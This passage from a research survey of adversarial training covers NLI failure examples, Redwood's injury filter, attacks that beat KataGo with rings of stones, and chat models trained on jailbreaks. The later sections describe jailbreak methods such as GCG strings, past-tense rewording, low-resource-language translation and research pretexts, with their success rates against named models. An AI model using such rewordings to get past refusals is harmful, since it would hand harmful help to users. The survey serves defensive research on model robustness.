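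That does not explain the harm that Kaushik and colleagues measured on outside datasets. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Wallace and colleagues kept every sentence that passed the label check, including attempts that failed to fool the model. Their adversarial collections are therefore most comparable to the random questions in the earlier study, which lowered RoBERTa's score by only 1.3 points on average, while the fooling questions lowered it by 5.9. Other possible reasons are that Wallace and colleagues had several people check every label and started with a model already trained on three large inference datasets. To separate these explanations, a study would have to run many rounds over thousands of passages, keep the successful and failed attempts apart, and test on outside material.

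### Failures that are really labelling errors

More recent work shows that wrong labels can badly contaminate a set of failures. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 10,000 inference examples from SNLI, a standard dataset. They then replaced some of the examples with others from the same source, keeping the total at 10,000. In one version, the replacements were examples that the trained model had got wrong, up to 500 for each of the three possible labels. These are failure witnesses, although nobody wrote them to fool a model. In another version, the replacements were the examples the model was least certain about, whether its answer was right or wrong.

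| Replacement examples | Accuracy on SNLI | Harder outside datasets | Easier outside datasets | Label errors in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% | 4% |
| Chosen at random | 92.6% | 59.5% | 79.2% | not given |
| Ones the model got wrong | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 54% |
| Ones the model was unsure of | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% | 24% |

Training on the failures did not improve scores on any test. Training on the uncertain examples raised scores by about 1.5 points on the harder outside datasets, but this gain became statistically significant only when the researchers increased the number of runs from five to 20. The two versions shared about a third of their examples.

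Arithmetic explains why more than half of the failures had the wrong label. Suppose 400 of 10,000 examples (4%) are mislabelled. A model with 92.5% accuracy disagrees with the given label on 750. If it usually answers the mislabelled examples correctly, nearly all 400 will count as failures, making up about 53% of the total. The close match with the observed 54% is partly luck, because one researcher judged the labels and people often disagree about inference. In general, label errors make up a larger share of apparent failures as a model improves, because the model makes fewer mistakes while the number of label errors stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem with altered pictures that no longer matched their labels.

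Stacey and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to write new examples. They requested longer passages and sentences that depended on several parts of the passage, and they discarded any example that did not receive the same label in all eight attempts. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 1.3 points on the harder outside datasets and 2.6 on the easier ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, gained 2.8 and 2.2 points. A third model, Command R, got worse on the harder datasets. Harder examples can evidently help current models when the labels are right, even if nobody has looked for failures. None of the replacements undid the damage from fine-tuning itself, which had lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the harder datasets from 64.8% to 59.6%.

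*Antares-Smaug* (November 2026) has the kind of control that the car-detector experiments lacked. It trained a model called Laya on 2,818 examples plus 761 altered by attacks, and compared this with training on the same 2,818 plus unaltered copies of the 761. Training on noisy characters lowered the success rate of noisy-character attacks by 5.8 percentage points. It also lowered the success rate of attacks with unusual Unicode characters, which were held out of training, by 3.7 points. The improvement carried over to a related attack, but it was small, and both kinds of attack remained largely unsolved.

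### A filter for injuries

In all of these studies, a wrong answer has no serious consequences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to know whether having people write attacks could nearly eliminate failures in a system where a single failure might be disastrous. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a harmless task. They had a language model continue pieces of fan fiction by one sentence and trained a second model, the filter, to block any continuation in which a character was injured. A failure was an injury that the filter let through.

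They attacked the filter in three stages and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote story snippets that contained an injury but scored below 5% on the filter's estimate of the chance of one. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the successful snippets. The researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the filter, for another 12,514 examples.
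3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a tool, which gave 4,904 more. It highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score, and clicking on a word brought up replacements sorted by how far they would lower it.

At each stage, the researchers replaced some of the ordinary snippets with adversarial ones, so every version of the filter trained on the same number of examples, 166,210.

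The main measure of success was the time contractors needed to find a new failure.

| Average time to find one failure | Original filter | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so the doubling is real, but it is modest. A determined person using the tool still needed less than half an hour to find a failure. The filter had trained on both kinds of attack, so neither row tests it on a kind it hadn't seen. The failures that contractors found in the final filter worked nearly as well against the earlier versions, so those weaknesses had been there all along and three stages of attack and retraining had not fixed them.

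### What two misses can show

The filter's performance on ordinary text appeared not to change. The original and final filters each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the ordinary test set, and false alarms fell slightly, from 25.5% of harmless snippets to 24.5%. The researchers had set the filter to block anything with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%, and they credit much of the low miss rate to this strict threshold. The threshold did not noticeably lower the quality of the stories, because the generator could try again after a snippet was blocked.

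Two misses out of 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but so few misses leave the true rate very uncertain. The upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the miss rate $p$ at which two or fewer misses would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{2447}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{2447-k}=0.025$$

This gives $p \approx 0.30\%$. The lower end, where two or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time, is about 0.01%. The final filter might therefore miss anywhere from one injury in 10,000 to one in 340, and the original filter has the same interval. Adversarial training could have made the filter several times better or worse on ordinary stories without this test detecting it.

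Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of improvement, because the final filter would still have had about a 14% chance of missing nothing if the true miss rate had stayed at 0.08%. With separate test sets, the researchers would have needed roughly 57,000 injurious snippets for each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate. Only 2.4% of the snippets contained an injury, so each test set would have needed well over two million labelled snippets. Testing both filters on the same snippets would have required fewer, but still far more than they had. The result rules out large damage to ordinary performance but provides almost no evidence on whether adversarial training made realistic failures rarer, which was the purpose of the project.

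### Redwood's second thoughts

Daniel Ziegler, the first author, was much more critical a few months later, writing under his forum name as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. He wrote that training had neither reduced the failure rate on random stories nor eliminated flagrant failures, and that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The filter estimated a 0.10% chance of injury, low enough to let the continuation through.

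Part of the explanation is that contractors were told to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, the continuation only hints that someone's throat was cut the day before. The training examples included few flagrant injuries, so the filter had little chance to learn to block them. Searching for low scores missed the severe failures, much as searching for severity missed the common failure in the invented chatbot with two unrelated failures.

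The filter had also learned little from the examples it did get. When the researchers moved the cut-off to an estimated 50% chance of injury, the final filter passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation snippets, although most contained an injury. Ziegler says the model was too small to learn from about 6,000 examples. By contrast, the adversarially trained image classifiers fitted every attacked training picture but failed on new ones.

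Attack times doubled, but dmz suspects that much of this apparent gain came from the filter recognizing "telltale signs" of the attacks and flagging text that looked like them. Contractors had found a few simple tricks and used them repeatedly, and the researchers updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. He argues that frequent updates would have stopped recognizable attacks from working and forced contractors to write failures that looked like ordinary stories. Wallace and colleagues' results lend this some support, since the most accurate model in their study was trained on sentences written against an updated model. But that model improved only on the passages it had trained on, so frequent updates alone may not produce a filter that works on all kinds of text.

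Ziegler doesn't regard the project as evidence against adversarial training, because better choices might have produced a better filter. In January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed Redwood's early work in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, and Shlegeris said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". He had asked a researcher who worked on constitutional classifiers, a later kind of filter for chatbots, whether the injury work had helped, and the answer was that it had not had much influence.

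## Go programs trained against the strategies that beat them

Redwood's injury filter was a small model, and people could disagree about whether a borderline snippet contained an injury. The board game Go avoids both problems. The best programs play far better than any human, and the rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether a failure is real.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and an empty point next to a group is called a liberty. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

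KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. Its creator, David Wu, describes the process in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win.
2. A search plays out the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions that follow. This gives better judgements than the network's first guess.
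3. KataGo plays many games against itself, choosing its moves with this search.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winners of the games. The improved network then goes back to step 1.

Researchers measure how much a Go program searches in visits. Each visit follows one line of play from the current position and usually adds one new position to the search. A late-2023 version of KataGo needed only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

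Self-play is a little like adversarial training, because each side can win by exploiting the other's mistakes. But the same network plays both sides, so neither side is likely to target a weakness that the network doesn't detect.

### A ring of stones

Starting in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program whose only goal was to beat a frozen copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained again, and the new adversary found a stranger weakness.

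The weakness involves cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that form a closed loop. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, when each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Its play was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

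Wu offers an explanation in comments on a forum post, *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its neighbours. To count a chain's liberties, the network might keep a running total from stone to stone, adding one liberty at a stone to the three counted to its east and passing a total of four to the west. This works for a chain with two ends. In a ring, the total comes back around and the network may count the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties could look as if it had ten. Wu found that the misjudgements disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring, even if he left the surrounded stones in place.

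Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so people who use KataGo to review their own games will hardly ever see one. But once a search had found the weakness, people could exploit it deliberately. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help.

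The weakness is also easy for people to understand and avoid. A human in KataGo's position can capture the stones inside the ring in time. If training on examples had taught KataGo the same idea, it should have handled rings of any size and shape.

### Practice from hand-picked positions

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players contributed more examples. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits.

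Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The last column below compares the adversary's total training compute with KataGo's, counting any earlier versions the adversary was built from.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
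|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that builds a larger ring. They started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, so the extra training took only 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.7% of KataGo's total. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third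 attempt.

In the gift exploit, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The game's "superko" rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue stones that had seemed lost. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games and usually harmless. When he changed the superko rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. He suspects it had learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters.

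The consequences of the gift appear within two or three moves, so extra search usually reveals them, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues had started training this adversary from an early version that didn't yet build rings, to encourage it to explore. The starting point can therefore affect which weaknesses an adversary finds.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

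KataGo's developers wanted a strong program for ordinary games, so they used few adversarial positions. Tseng and colleagues cared more about resisting attacks. They trained the June 2022 network against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds.

In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data. In preliminary trials, a share of at least 20% often made the defender much weaker at ordinary Go, while a share of 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

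With enough search, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against three it had not trained on. One continued the existing series, and the other two had no access to the intermediate defenders.

| New adversary | Compute compared with the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
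| Next in the series | 26% | not given | 59% |
| Leaves many of its own stones open to capture | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Passes on its first few moves | 9% | 91% | 5% |

All three adversaries won by building rings. The defence still had some effect, since the two independent adversaries rarely won at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network. But more search did not make the defender safe, as the adversary that continued the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

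The 5% figure in one respect understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defense. The defender's total of about 28,300 GPU-days includes 21,700 for training the original KataGo network and most of the rest for training adversaries. Learning to resist the attacks took only 282 GPU-days. The adversary that won 81% of games used about 1,400, nearly five times as much.

### Memorized attacks or too little practice

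The defender may have memorized particular attacks without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. It kept losing to new versions of the attack, whose rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the arrangement of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly matter to a human, who could almost certainly beat every version after learning to beat one.

However, some of the training carried over. The cyclic adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 5% against the nine-round defender, which had never trained against it. Successive defenders got better at resisting this attack until the fourth round and then stopped improving. These results suggest that the defenders did more than memorize their opponents' moves.

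Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal signals for a position containing a ring with those for a position in which a single changed stone broke it. Training on cyclic positions had altered these signals in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The network may therefore have begun to represent rings differently, although this comparison used only one pair of positions.

The other reading is that the training was too small and too uniform. The nine rounds of defence used only 1.3% as much compute as the original KataGo network. Each round had one adversary, which the researchers had trained from the previous one. Wu points out that there are an enormous number of kinds of cyclic fight, depending on the size of the ring, the liberties of each group and whether the stones inside can survive. Once an adversary wins with one kind, its training does little to make it try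 others. The contractors who attacked the injury filter similarly had little reason to look for new attacks once they had one that worked.

Finding new attacks was the main obstacle to training the defender further. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. If attacks took less compute to find, more rounds would be possible, but the attacks would also need to be more varied. *GPT-Red* (2026) achieved this variety with language models by training an attacker against several defenders at once.

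More training on cyclic positions may not be enough to fix the weakness. By May 2024, KataGo had done 4.7 times as much of this training as it had by May 2023, yet the adversary trained against the later network won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 47% a year earlier. The networks and adversaries also differed in other ways, so these results don't show that KataGo had become easier to beat, but they give little reason to think the weakness was about to disappear.

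The defender seems to have learned something broader than the individual attacks but much narrower than the idea a human would learn. Nobody has yet shown whether a far larger and more varied set of attacks would teach it that idea. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of ring, liberties and surrounding groups can always fall outside the training examples. As with the retrained image classifiers, good results on old attacks don't show how KataGo would do against a newly trained adversary.

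### A network that sees the whole board

If KataGo misjudges rings because its convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points, a different design might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play, without adversarial positions. With enough search, it played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against them.

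The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, giving the losing side a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%.

A network can therefore have this weakness without convolutions. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, which both designs share and which rarely produces the positions a network would need to learn about rings. Their transformer had only 16 layers, so a deeper one might do better. The experiment also doesn't show whether a transformer would learn more than a convolutional network from the same cyclic examples.

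The choice of network may still affect how often an attack works. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's probability of success was 23.9% for this network and 70.4% for a purely convolutional one. But these were fixed games, and Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network.

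KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it does not report any tests against cyclic attacks.

### The cost in ordinary games

The nine rounds of training made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was about 107 points below the network it started from on the Elo scale, which converts differences in strength into expected results. A player with a lead of 107 points should win this share of games:

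$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-107/400}} \approx 0.65$$

The original network won 66% of games against the defender. The defender was still far stronger than any human, so most people wouldn't notice the drop in strength.

Some of the drop in playing strength may have come from other changes. To simplify the work, Tseng and colleagues switched off many of KataGo's usual self-play features, including handicap games and varied openings. They didn't train a comparison network with these features off and no adversary, so it's unclear how much of the drop the adversarial games caused.

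KataGo's ordinary strength continued to rise in its main training run, which used far fewer adversarial games. The May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the December 2023 one. But there was no comparison with a version trained for the same time on ordinary games alone, so a small loss of strength from the adversarial games could have gone unnoticed.

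## Chat models trained on jailbreaks

Attackers have more options against a chatbot than against KataGo, because they can type anything instead of only placing stones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. To train on jailbreaks, developers usually pair each one with a refusal and mix in ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.

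Developers get these attacks from four main sources. The first is a search that adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to change the string until the model is likely to comply. The best-known method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The resulting string usually looks like gibberish. A second kind of search changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, much as an image attack changes pixels. This takes far less computation, but the changed embeddings generally don't match any text that a person could type. Developers can also use another language model to reword a request, for instance by presenting it as research, or collect jailbreaks that users have written.

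### The past tense and Zulu

In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training text (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*). GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the English originals but with nearly half of the versions in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several such languages succeeded about 79% of the time. In languages with more training text, the rate stayed below 15%.

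Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found an even simpler failure. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people used to do it. They made 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one reply harmful.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
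|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense version worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. With a stricter judge, GPT-4o's attack success rate after 20 attempts was 65%. The early reasoning model o1-preview often gave general answers, which were less useful to an attacker than the table suggests.

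R2D2 matters most here because its developers trained it on GCG strings, making new ones as the model changed. The training protected it against GCG. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) attacked R2D2 with GCG on 40 requests and never succeeded. But R2D2 failed on almost every request reworded in the past tense and nearly as often in the future tense, so it was vulnerable to rewording in general.

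Training a model to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense stopped the past-tense attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other requests. When the refusals made up 5% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused more harmless requests. The defense worked on new topics, but the test used the same kind of rewording as the training.

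The two failures may have different causes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to generalize across languages, and find it curious that it doesn't generalize across tenses. GPT-4's results are consistent with generalization across languages if refusals carry over to languages the model handles well but not to those it handles poorly. Poor language ability can't explain the past-tense failure, because any chat model handles the past tense fluently.

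### Models of 2025 and 2026

Translation has become a much weaker attack on the best models. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that low-resource languages drew unsafe output about three times as often as high-resource ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated that test on 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). Both rates are high, so the small gap doesn't mean the models are safe. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did marginally better in the low-resource languages. Gemini 3 Pro did 2.8 percentage points worse, Mistral Large 3 did 8.8 points worse, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did 17.4 points worse.

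*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found a similar split among open models. It compared 200 harmful requests in English with versions in up to 60 languages. With translation, attack success stayed at about 0.5% for Qwen3.5 27B but rose from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo 3.1 32B. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). The translated versions also varied the wording and details, so translation may not explain all of Olmo's increase.

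*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that single translated prompts no longer got past the guardrails of models such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but conversations over several turns drew harmful replies 59.5% of the time when software ran them and 77% when people did. Human translators raised the success rate in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30%, so poor machine translation had made the models look safer than they were.

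Recent evidence on past-tense prompts comes from image generators. At the largest attack budget in *PAST2HARM* (2026), these prompts succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-Image-2 and 57% on Gemini Nano Banana Pro, about twice the rates for the future tense. Image generators rely on different filters from chat models, so it's hard to say how GPT-5.2 would respond to past-tense prompts. A plausible pretext can still work on recent chat models. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a request presented as graduate research succeeded in the first round against both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was tested in only five conversations, too few to show how common such failures are.

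In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but the large models Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may be recognizing the attacks by their style, as dmz suspected the injury filter was doing. If so, tests made of well-known jailbreaks will overstate how well these models handle harmful requests in ordinary words.

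### Two robust risks

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues traced both failures to gaps in the training prompts. Let $\ell_{rob}(x,y;\theta)$ be the highest loss that any permitted change $\delta\in\Delta$ to the embeddings of prompt $x$ can produce. The loss here is high when the model is likely to give a harmful response $y$. Two averages of this quantity matter:

$$R_{emp}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell_{rob}]\qquad R_{pop}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}[\ell_{rob}]$$

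Adversarial training reduces the first, the empirical robust risk, which averages over the training set $D$. The second, the population robust risk, averages over $q$, the natural distribution of prompts and responses. Hu and colleagues restrict $q$ to pairs with a harmful response, so it describes the prompts that lead to harmful text in natural language.

Suppose 70% of those prompts are direct requests, 30% ask about the past, and the training set contains only direct requests. After training, the robust loss is 0.1 on direct requests and 2 on questions about the past. The empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.67. Searching harder around each direct request could at most reduce the loss on direct requests to 0, which would leave the population risk at 0.6. Adding a few past-tense prompts to the training set would probably help much more.

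Hu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of attack. A data-specific prompt is likely to lead to harmful text in natural language, and it should work on many models because they learn from much of the same text. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to lead to harmful text in natural language but works on one model because of quirks in its parameters, so it rarely transfers to others. Past-tense questions fit the data-specific description, since they worked on every model Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried. GCG strings are the standard example of model-specific prompts.

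The distinction between them isn't sharp. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took GCG strings that other researchers had optimized on the model Vicuna and tried them on two OpenAI models. The strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI may have trained the newer model to resist them. An attack that no user would ever write can also transfer because several models share a flaw.

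### Distributional Adversarial Training

If the problem is missing prompts, an obvious remedy is to generate more of them. Hu and colleagues do this in a method called Distributional Adversarial Training, or DAT:

1. Take a harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection, together with the compliant answer an attacker would want.
2. Keep the answer fixed and have a diffusion language model write 1,000 prompts that could have come before it. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage.
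3. Try all 1,000 prompts on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 that work best. This gave 1,600 prompts in all.
4. Perturb each prompt's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely, then adjust the model's parameters to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{harm},\;x\sim p^{diff}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{ref}\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda L_{KL}$$

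Here $D_{harm}$ is the set of harmful answers, $p^{diff}$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts, $p_\theta$ is the probability the trained model assigns to an answer, and $y_{ref}$ is a refusal. If the harmful answer has a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.05, the difference of logarithms is about 1.4. If training changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.5, the difference falls to about −3.9. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes changes in how the model responds in ordinary conversations.

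To justify replacing natural prompts with generated ones, Hu and colleagues prove that

$$|R_{pop}(\theta)-R_{diff}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{diff}$ is the robust risk on the diffusion model's prompts. $M$ is a limit on the size of the robust loss, which must always lie between $-M$ and $M$. The other symbol, $\varepsilon$, limits the average total variation distance between the natural prompts for a harmful answer and the generated ones. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The proof uses a standard fact: the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ can change by at most $2M$ times that distance when one distribution replaces the other.

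The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the diffusion model's prompts match natural ones. If 30% of natural prompts were in a style the model never produces, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.3 and the two risks could differ by 0.6$M$. Hu and colleagues assume $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it. They show that the generated prompts are more varied than GCG strings and transfer better to other models, but a varied set of prompts can still be far from what people write.

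Step 3 also weakens the guarantee, because keeping only the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts changes their distribution. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, the selected prompts would be at a distance of about 1 − 0.016 = 0.984 from natural ones. The bound would then be 1.97$M$, which is almost no guarantee, because any two averages between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most 2$M$. The theorem therefore doesn't support selecting prompts this way, though it may still be a good idea.

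The two kinds of error are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Hu and colleagues limit the number of steps the search takes but put no practical limit on the size of an embedding change. Better coverage in the starting prompts helps partly because this search is weak. A perfect search with no size limit could turn a direct request into a past-tense one of similar length, so the choice of starting prompts would matter much less.

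### What DAT resists

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests from another public collection, JailbreakBench. An attack succeeds on a request if any of its attempts succeeds. PAIR has a language model revise the request repeatedly, Best-of-N scrambles the request's letters and words in 1,000 ways, and Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Inpainting | At least one attack |
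|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

DAT looks far better than its rivals in the last column, and its advantage was larger on Qwen2.5 14B, at 18% against 75% for the next best method. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the Inpainting attack, which generates prompts by the same method that supplied DAT's training data, so the test used new requests but not a new kind of attack. On the four attacks that DAT had not trained on, it did about as well as training on perturbed embeddings alone. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated prompts, although failures on such prompts motivated the method.

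Llama 3 8B lost little general ability in training. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 64%. Qwen2.5 14B lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 4.6 on a set of easy science questions. Both models became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

When the model was trained only on natural-looking diffusion prompts, without a search around them, Inpainting's success rate fell to 23%, lower than with full DAT, but scrambled text still succeeded 88% of the time. Training on perturbed embeddings worked better against scrambled text and worse against Inpainting. Each method mostly protected against attacks that resembled its training data.

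In two other experiments, Hu and colleagues varied the generated prompts used for training. Raising the number of prompts per harmful request from one to 16 cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. They also trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts out of each 1,000 and another on the 16 least effective, tuning both to answer harmless requests equally often. Inpainting succeeded 22% of the time against the first model and 61% against the second. Even training on one effective prompt per request, which left the rate at 54%, worked better than training on the 16 least effective.

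Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training needs data-specific prompts. But both groups of prompts came from the same diffusion model, and the researchers sorted them by how well they worked on the model about to be trained. The experiment shows that a model learns more from prompts that succeed against it than from prompts it already resists, but it doesn't show whether natural failures are better training data than artificial ones. The result also seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues, whose models did worse when trained only on the questions that fooled BERT. However, Kaushik and colleagues saw the damage mainly on outside datasets, whereas Hu and colleagues measured resistance to attacks.

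### Rewordings and embeddings together

MixAT, by Dékány and colleagues, was an earlier attempt to combine text attacks with embedding attacks. In half of the training batches, it rewords each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. It leaves the requests plain in the other half, and perturbs the embeddings in both. The researchers also trained models on rewordings alone, on embedding perturbations alone, and on both kinds of attack applied separately, which makes this the most informative comparison among these studies.

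The results below are for Zephyr 7B, which R2D2's developers also started from. Every attack except the persuasive rewordings is new to the models trained on rewordings, embeddings or both. PAIR also rewords requests, but revises them in response to the model's replies. The last column counts a request if any attack succeeded on it, including two attacks that the table leaves out.

| Training | Plain request | Persuasive rewordings | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one |
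|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG strings (R2D2) | 7.5% | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
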